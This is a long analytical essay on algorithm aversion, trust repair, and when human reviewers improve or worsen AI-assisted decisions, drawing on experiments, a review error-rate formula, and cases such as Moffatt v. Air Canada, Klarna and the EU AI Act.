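People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when the alternative makes worse ones. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used information from real MBA students' applications to predict how well those students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

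The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Before the main task, one group saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students, one made its own predictions and saw how accurate they were, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, which paid a dollar for each close prediction. The average bonus was $1.78 for the model's predictions and $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

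Other studies in the series found the same result when participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and when they chose between the model and another participant. People's errors on the airline task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model outperform the human. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

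Participants seem to have drawn stronger conclusions from the model's mistakes than from human ones. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in human predictions fell much less after people saw their own errors, from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could have been due to chance. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes that a machine will keep repeating an error has more reason to lose confidence in it after one mistake than in a colleague who can learn.

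Excessive expectations may have contributed. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Disappointment cannot be the whole explanation, though, because even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

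Both updating rules assume that people keep using the service and so keep seeing its successes. Algorithm aversion undermines this assumption, because someone who abandons an algorithm after one error never sees the 19 successes that would have restored their trust. Bank customers often cannot leave, so they may keep using a system they no longer trust.

### Some control over the output

Giving people a little control makes them much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test. They told everyone that the available model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 73 per cent among those who could overrule half of its predictions,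 and 76 per cent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

In a second study, with 816 people, the amount of control people had over the model hardly affected whether they chose it, as long as they had some. When they could not change its predictions, 47 per cent chose it, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5 and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. People did not use all the freedom they had, and those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the predictions by 1.33 on average. Participants with some control also made smaller errors, because more of them relied on the model, which predicted more accurately than they did. A third study found that people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again after learning how they had done.

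These results are encouraging for designers but a problem for anyone who treats willingness to use a service as proof of its quality. Allowing an adjustment of 2 percentiles raised use by 21 percentage points, although so small a change can hardly correct a bad prediction. A bank could similarly gain customers' cooperation by giving them a box in which to describe a payment, without preventing any wrongful freezes. Miss R gave Santander advance notice, but its system still blocked her payment.

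Control can also reduce trust when it means correcting the machine's mistakes. In the first of three experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants worked with a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only marked whether the system was right, while others redrew the boxes. Those who redrew them trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Telling people that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. Participants in every group thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

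The effect disappeared in the other two experiments, where people adjusted a list of the words that best indicated the topic of a text. The choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, so participants may have felt that they were tailoring the system to their taste rather than correcting its mistakes. The adjustments in the study of maths scores may have felt similar, because nobody knew the right answer at the time. A customer who has to tell a chatbot three times that a payment is for a house is in a less promising position, because the chatbot keeps getting a fact wrong.

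### Repairing trust

After a failure, an organisation can try to restore trust by apologising (accepting blame and expressing regret), denying blame, explaining the cause or promising to do better. We can treat a successful repair in the updating rule as cancelling part of the loss. If an apology restored half of what the customer lost in the earlier example, trust would be 0.64 instead of 0.48, and recovery would take 12 successes instead of 19.

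These remedies seem to work less well after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert, at the University of Michigan, tested all four with a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. By the third mistake, none of them fully restored trust. In the opinion article *Your Customers Trust Humans More Than AI*, Klein, a software company's marketing executive, applies the finding to customer service and concludes that early failures can damage trust permanently. An experiment with a robot is not enough to support that conclusion. There is also no reason to think that three mistakes is the limit at a bank, where one frozen house payment may do more harm than several misunderstood questions, and where a refund can repair some damage that words cannot.

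The finding does fit a simple account of why apologies work. From the first apology, the customer learns that the organisation knows about the fault and means to fix it. If the same fault recurs, the customer learns that the organisation either could not fix it or did not try, and a second apology carries less information than the first. A promise is riskier still, because an organisation that breaks it, as Isabel's bank did, has failed in integrity as well as ability.

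How an automated agent communicates after a failure also affects customers' feelings. Septianto (2026), in *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service*, describes University of Queensland experiments, including one in which people dealt with either a text chatbot or a voicebot after a service problem. Those who used the chatbot reported more relief, and people who felt more relief rated the service better. Septianto suggests that typing is slower than speaking and gives angry customers time to cool down, but says the less human-like option did better only in some situations. Customers with urgent problems, such as an hour left to save a house purchase, may not want to be slowed down.

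In separate research, a robot that said it understood customers were "feeling angry" seemed more emotionally competent and left them more satisfied than one that said they were "feeling bad", because it had identified the emotion accurately. Such remarks may make an encounter more pleasant without making people accept a machine's authority to decide, as Bigman and Gray found with their expressive computer. The relief and satisfaction in the Queensland research are not the same as trust, since a customer may feel calmer after a chat and still move their savings elsewhere.

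### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records in detail how a customer came to rely on a chatbot and what the company did when the chatbot's answer turned out to be wrong. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that the reduction could not be claimed after travel.

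Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted. It refused to pay the refund and argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

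The case is good evidence about reliance because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and found that believing the chatbot was reasonable. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. Moffatt therefore had no way to judge how far to trust the chatbot, because nothing marked it as less reliable than the page it linked to.

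Air Canada admitted the chatbot's error and offered compensation but denied responsibility. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, a chatbot that misstates a policy shows a lack of ability, while a company that admits the error but refuses to put it right invites doubts about its integrity. The decision does not measure how far Moffatt or anyone else stopped trusting the airline, so any wider loss of trust is an inference. The case also gives little support for human contact as a safeguard. Moffatt phoned the airline on the first day and asked an employee how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against applying after travel.

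### Commonwealth Bank's voicebot

In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voicebot. The bank had expected the voicebot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls rose, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* describes how managers offered staff overtime and told team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months, and reversed the cuts. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that affected staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave.

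The bank failed to predict how many staff it would need. It might also have lost customers' trust, if people tried the voicebot, gave up on it and rang again for a person. But calls could equally have risen for unrelated reasons. To find out, the bank would have to trace how many callers had already tried the voicebot and what they had wanted. The documented loss of trust is among employees, whose union told them never to trust employers to do the right thing. The union was a party to the dispute and had reason to present the reversal as a victory over AI. The bank still uses automation, and Septianto notes that its AI platform now handles more than 2 million conversations a month.

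### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is a more ambiguous case. OpenAI, which supplies the model behind Klarna's assistant, reported that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents for customer satisfaction. In May 2025, however, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He wanted customers to know they could always reach a human.

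The pilot began with two agents, and Siemiatkowski hoped that its recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already employed through contractors. Many people took this as a retreat from AI. Klein, for instance, writes that Klarna went back to what worked. But a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring the pilot's freelance agents, the company was still not replacing employees who left. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski said a week later that the headlines were wrong and that AI was taking on more of the work. By then the assistant was doing the work of about 800 people. It resolved chats in an average of two minutes, compared with eleven for human agents, and led to 25 per cent fewer repeat enquiries.

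The financial results are clearer than the effect on customers. Klarna reported in February 2026 that since the end of 2022 its revenue had grown by 104 per cent, while its operating expenses had fallen by 8 per cent and its headcount by 49 per cent. Siemiatkowski expects the roles that last to be mainly in managing relationships with retailers, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

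Klarna sends its harder cases to people, so equal satisfaction scores do not show that the assistant and the human staff would do equally well on the same cases. A customer disputing a debt also depends on the service in a way that someone asking whether a payment has gone through does not. Siemiatkowski's promise that a human will always be available is a judgement about what customers need in order to trust the company, and Klarna's figures on cost, speed and satisfaction do not test it. The company could test it by offering the guarantee to a random half of its customers and seeing whether they were more willing than the rest to bring Klarna a serious problem.

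## What a human reviewer adds and where review fails

Offering customers a person may win Klarna some trust, but only a different test could show whether that person prevents mistakes. For this purpose we can treat review as error detection. A machine produces an output for each case, and a reviewer either lets it stand or overrides it. Suppose the machine gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a share d of those errors, and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs. Then:

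error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the machine's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer adds.

Suppose a bank's software decides on 10,000 payments and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of these corrects 120 and misses 80. If the reviewer also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, that creates 294 new errors. The bank ends up with 374 errors, against 200 without review. Although the reviewer catches most of the wrong decisions and leaves most of the correct ones alone, 294 of their 414 changes introduce errors.

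### The break-even point

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they add:

e × d > (1 − e) × f, which is the same as d ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

| Machine's error rate (e) | d must exceed f by a factor of | Highest f at which a reviewer who catches 60% of errors breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
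| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more chances to overturn a correct output. When 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good if they also overturn more than about 2 per cent of the correct outputs.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they rarely do equal harm. In the example, review is still worthwhile if each error the reviewer corrects would have done more than 2.45 times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds. A bank might well meet that condition if its reviewer stops large frauds and the added errors are short delays, but not if the delays cause people like Ruth to lose their homes.

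The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model checked financial briefs drafted by another AI. The researchers counted each line checked as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it saved time only if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

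A bank also does not have to review every case. Suppose it reviews only frozen payments, and half of them are genuine. The filter is then wrong in 50 per cent of the reviewed cases, so review reduces errors as long as d is larger than f. Ruth's analyst is therefore much more likely to help than a colleague who rechecks every payment, although reviewing only freezes does not catch frauds that the filter let through.

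In practice d and f tend to rise and fall together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) from how readily they report an error (response bias). A reviewer who becomes more suspicious without becoming more sensitive raises both d and f. Under the simplest version of the theory, the reviewer in the example could have the same sensitivity but intervene less readily, catching 33 per cent of errors and wrongly overturning 0.5 per cent of correct outputs. The bank would then have about 183 errors, slightly fewer than without review. Urging reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore increase the total number of errors when errors are rare.

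All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs are wrong. With a payment, the bank can usually find out later. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that fairness in hiring is harder to judge, because EU courts have tended to assess discrimination by context rather than by a statistical measure. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a shortlist is unfair and have no definitive way to establish who is right.

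### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can begin as soon as the reviewer sees the output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score acts as an anchor, so the judge notices facts that fit it more than facts that do not. A reviewer who is anchored like this can examine a file at length and find only support for the machine's answer.

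*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

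People can also perform worse with bad advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below baseline. It adds that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check, even though checking is most needed then.

General training does not seem to stop an AI's errors from misleading reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received suggestions with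 serious errors planted in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, repeated the exercise with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion, which the researchers calculated from three other AI models' judgements. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. In both trials, half the suggestions in the faulty set were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system with that error rate.

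When errors are rare, reviewers have less reason to look for them. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to divert attention from a reliable system to other work, and that a long period without consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Dull work and exhaustion also make it harder to concentrate. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after driving itself for just under 20 minutes. According to the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The car alerted her 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*.

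This undermines the formula's assumption that d stays the same as the machine improves. Suppose the bank halves its software's error rate to 1 per cent, and its reviewer, now less alert, catches 40 per cent of errors instead of 60. To break even, the reviewer can overturn at most 0.4 per cent of correct outputs, down from 1.2 per cent.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skill to recognise errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who no longer control a process by hand get out of practice, yet they must take over when something unusual happens. Designers also automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the less capable human to check the machine. Bainbridge concluded, in a passage EDPS quotes, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". There is less evidence that people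 lose skills by using language models. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) collects warnings about this, largely from viewpoint and survey papers.

Time pressure weakens review more quickly. Organisations usually automate to save time, and careful review uses up the saving. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's draft reply than writing their own. A busy doctor can save that time by editing less.

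Many doctors seem to approve faulty AI drafts without correcting them. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. On average they missed two-thirds of the erroneous messages, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Academic peer reviewers did no better in controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). They found between a quarter and a third of planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little.

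Some reviewers lack the information they need. An analyst who sees only Ruth's fraud score and recent payments cannot know that she is buying a flat. The evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers the machine's reasons helps. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, probably because the explanation made it more convincing.

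Other reviewers have the information but no real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Its advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in that position might spot every error without being able to correct any of them, so d would be zero for the job seeker.

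### Why reviewers overturn correct outputs

The studies of doctors' messages and academic manuscripts measured only what reviewers missed. The formula also includes the harm reviewers can do by intervening when they should not. They may intervene because they are overconfident, or because they distrust the machine after seeing it fail, as people did in the forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs may overwrite outputs just to feel needed.

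Reviewers' own preferences also affect their decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a test of this that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and professionals earned more by choosing those who had done well.

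About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. As a result, they earned no more than people without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Without AI, participants had favoured women and Germans. The generic AI shifted their choices against women and Italians, while the fair AI removed the gender bias but not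 the nationality bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary professionals will not reliably stop an AI from discriminating. It is weaker evidence about trained overseers whose job is to prevent discrimination, since participants earned money for picking high performers and nothing for being fair. The fair models were also less accurate, at about 85 per cent compared with 91 or 92 per cent, so correcting the bias could have cost participants money. But real employers create similar conflicts. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

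### People and AI compared with either alone

Experiments that score the final decision count both the errors a reviewer misses and those the reviewer adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a human in the loop does.

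The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which the researchers call "augmentation". But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), so on average there was no "synergy". The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

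One of the pooled studies, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, shows that human involvement can help on one task and hurt on another. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right about 55 per cent of the time on reviews and 81 per cent on birds. Adding people to the AI lowered its accuracy to 69 per cent on reviews but raised it to 90 per cent on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

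Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected newer studies, all using generative AI, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few researchers tested the AI by itself. The studies also varied widely, and the agents may have made mistakes, which the team checked for only in small samples.

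The right comparison depends on what the service did before. A hospital whose doctors already make diagnoses can reasonably ask whether AI helps them. A bank whose software already freezes accounts needs to know whether adding an analyst improves the results, so the right comparison is with AI alone.

Doctors with access to a language model can perform worse than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those doctors scored 76 per cent on invented cases, compared with 74 per cent for the rest, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

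The disappointing results may be partly due to how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most lacked features that help participants learn, such as feedback on outcomes. Studies that gave feedback showed higher synergy, though this finding is tentative. Many real reviewers also lack feedback. If an analyst upholds the freeze on Ruth's payment and she takes her business elsewhere, the analyst may never learn that the payment was genuine.

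### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues draw these failures together into four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. Ruth's analyst needs a working control that releases the money.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. The analyst needs to learn about the flat and the one o'clock deadline.
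- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out. An analyst too exhausted to concentrate fails this condition even with full information and authority.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to everyone's interests. An analyst whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly may not.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An analyst who lacks one of them may still be blamed but, on this account, does not deserve it. People in that position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and contributed less to a crash than those who had one.

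*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that experts at a 2025 seminar adopted all four conditions. But the conditions describe the overseer rather than the results. The reviewer who turned 200 errors into 374 might have had authority, a full file, a clear head and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this reviewer must have lacked sufficient knowledge, but nobody could discover that without counting the errors.

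In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which resembles the supervisor's job at Ruth's bank. In the formula, a real-time reviewer can affect only d and f, while someone who repairs a faulty filter like Wells Fargo's lowers e for every customer.

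EDPS restates the four conditions and lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to neglect them, each with a case that contradicts it.

| False assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
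| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Outside advisers on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to alter it |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software on which they had little training |
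| Operators have adequate means to override the system | Polish employment advisers had formal power but little practical chance to use it |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments after reading simple explanations of bad advice |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's unsafe cancer recommendations |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a tool that predicts partner violence |
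| Operators are able to do it | Uber's safety driver was not watching the road |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme worked to targets that put the number of debt notices before accuracy |

The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so they illustrate how it can fail but can't be used to estimate how often. The assumption that reviewers can make up for a poor system may be the most damaging, because an organisation that relies on them to catch errors has less reason to test and repair its software.

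### Where a person helps

Review works well when the machine makes many errors and people can recognise them. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A doctor who was in the room can check the draft against their memory of what the patient said.

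People can also find facts that the machine never had. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefits, in which some kinds of error leave no trace that an AI could flag. If staff checked only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions would meet their target for payment errors, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect. If staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 would. The simulation assumes that these errors exist and that ordinary review can find them, so its estimate of what people add depends on both assumptions.

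The machine's error rate is likely to be higher than its average in unusual cases, which makes the break-even condition easier to meet, but those cases are hard to identify. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The machine decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, this has made the joint decisions more accurate. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI also did better when they divided the work, but that comparison was exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

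A bank could use a second AI instead of a person to check the first, but the two AIs may make the same mistakes. If two independent checks each miss 40 per cent of errors, 16 per cent escape both. If both checks miss the same errors, 40 per cent still escape. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

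A varied group of AI systems can catch more errors than any one of them alone, but it still misses some. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined systems may also have flagged much that was correct.

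Human reviewers also miss many omissions, but they may not share AI judges' particular difficulty with them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges were much worse at noticing what a clinical note left out, whereas the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A person who catches a third of all errors could still be more valuable than a second AI that catches two-thirds, if the person catches errors that the first AI always misses.

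That advantage depends on the person having different information from the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements can also coincide, because both may rely on the same data and conventional assumptions. An analyst who rereads the payment history that triggered Ruth's freeze will probably find it suspicious too, but can learn that the sale is real by ringing her solicitor on a number found independently.

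## Whether trust is a good reason to require a human

A human reviewer can add errors as well as remove them, so a law that requires one needs a justification. Lawmakers often cite trust. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains the reasoning. Oversight is expected to reduce the risks, which should lead people to trust AI and therefore adopt it, bringing economic and social benefits.

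The argument from trust combines an argument about getting people to use a service with one about making the service reliable. Defenders of a human requirement also argue that somebody should have the job of doubting the machine, and, separately, that organisations owe people an answer from a person. A bank would hire a different kind of employee depending on which argument it followed.

### Getting people to use the service

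The argument from uptake is:

1. The automated service would benefit the people who used it.
2. Many of them will not use it unless a person takes part.
3. The law should help people to obtain such benefits.
4. Therefore the law should require a person to take part.

The second premise is well supported. In-Mind reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces risk. Even a human whose role is purely symbolic can make a process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when people pay with a phone.

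In a small experiment, people rated a chart as more accurate when they were told that humans had validated it. Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Ties of Trust*, asked 29 people, many of them students, to try a tool that uses ChatGPT to analyse Greek politicians' pre-election speeches. Everyone saw two charts of how polarising the speeches were. The researchers told 14 people that ChatGPT had produced both charts by different methods, and told the other 15 that humans had also validated the second. On a five-point scale, the first group rated the second chart's accuracy at 3.50 and the other group at 3.93. After everyone was told that data journalists had validated it, the first group's rating rose to 3.86, while the other group's stayed at 3.93.

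The chart did not change, so any effect came from the announcement. Paraschou and colleagues conclude that human involvement significantly increases trust, but the margins of error around 3.50 and 3.93 overlap, and in a study this small the difference could be due to chance. The first group had also preferred the second chart to the first (3.50 against 2.86) before hearing about a human. In interviews, some participants doubted that journalists could be neutral about politics, so it may matter who the human is.

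Such findings support the uptake argument but also suggest the main objection to it, that a visible human can raise trust without raising quality. In-Mind describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors approve treatment plans drafted by an AI called DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more even if the doctors' approval makes them no more accurate, and may expect explanations that the doctors cannot give. In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) suspect a commercial motive, arguing that policy and academic writing has come to treat trust in AI as a commodity because services need trusting users to harvest data at scale.

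Defenders can reply that their argument assumes the service is already good. A reassuring doctor helps patients who would otherwise avoid an accurate scan out of fear. But a legal requirement covers good and bad services alike, and if every service must have a person involved, customers can't use that person's presence to judge a particular service. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt make a related criticism of the AI Act. They argue that it conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A regulator can decide that society should tolerate a risk without giving the people who bear it any reason to trust the service.

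It is also unclear why a law is needed to increase uptake. A company that loses customers because it has no human staff already has a commercial reason to hire some. Companies lack that reason when customers cannot leave, but then nobody needs to persuade them to use the service. Ruth, for example, cannot opt out of her bank's fraud filter. The uptake argument is therefore weakest for the services people depend on most.

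### Making the service reliable

In the argument from reliability, trust depends on quality:

1. People should trust a service only as far as its performance justifies.
2. A person who can correct the software improves its performance.
3. Customers cannot check the software themselves, so the law must secure good performance for them.
4. Therefore the law should require a person who can correct the software.

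The second premise does not always hold, as the break-even calculation showed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require.

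Green argues that this failure leads to a worse one, because the policies make faulty tools look legitimate. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". This is a sensible limit if the review works, but otherwise the rule permits a tool that the agency might have been unable to defend without the review requirement, and gives the public a false sense of security.

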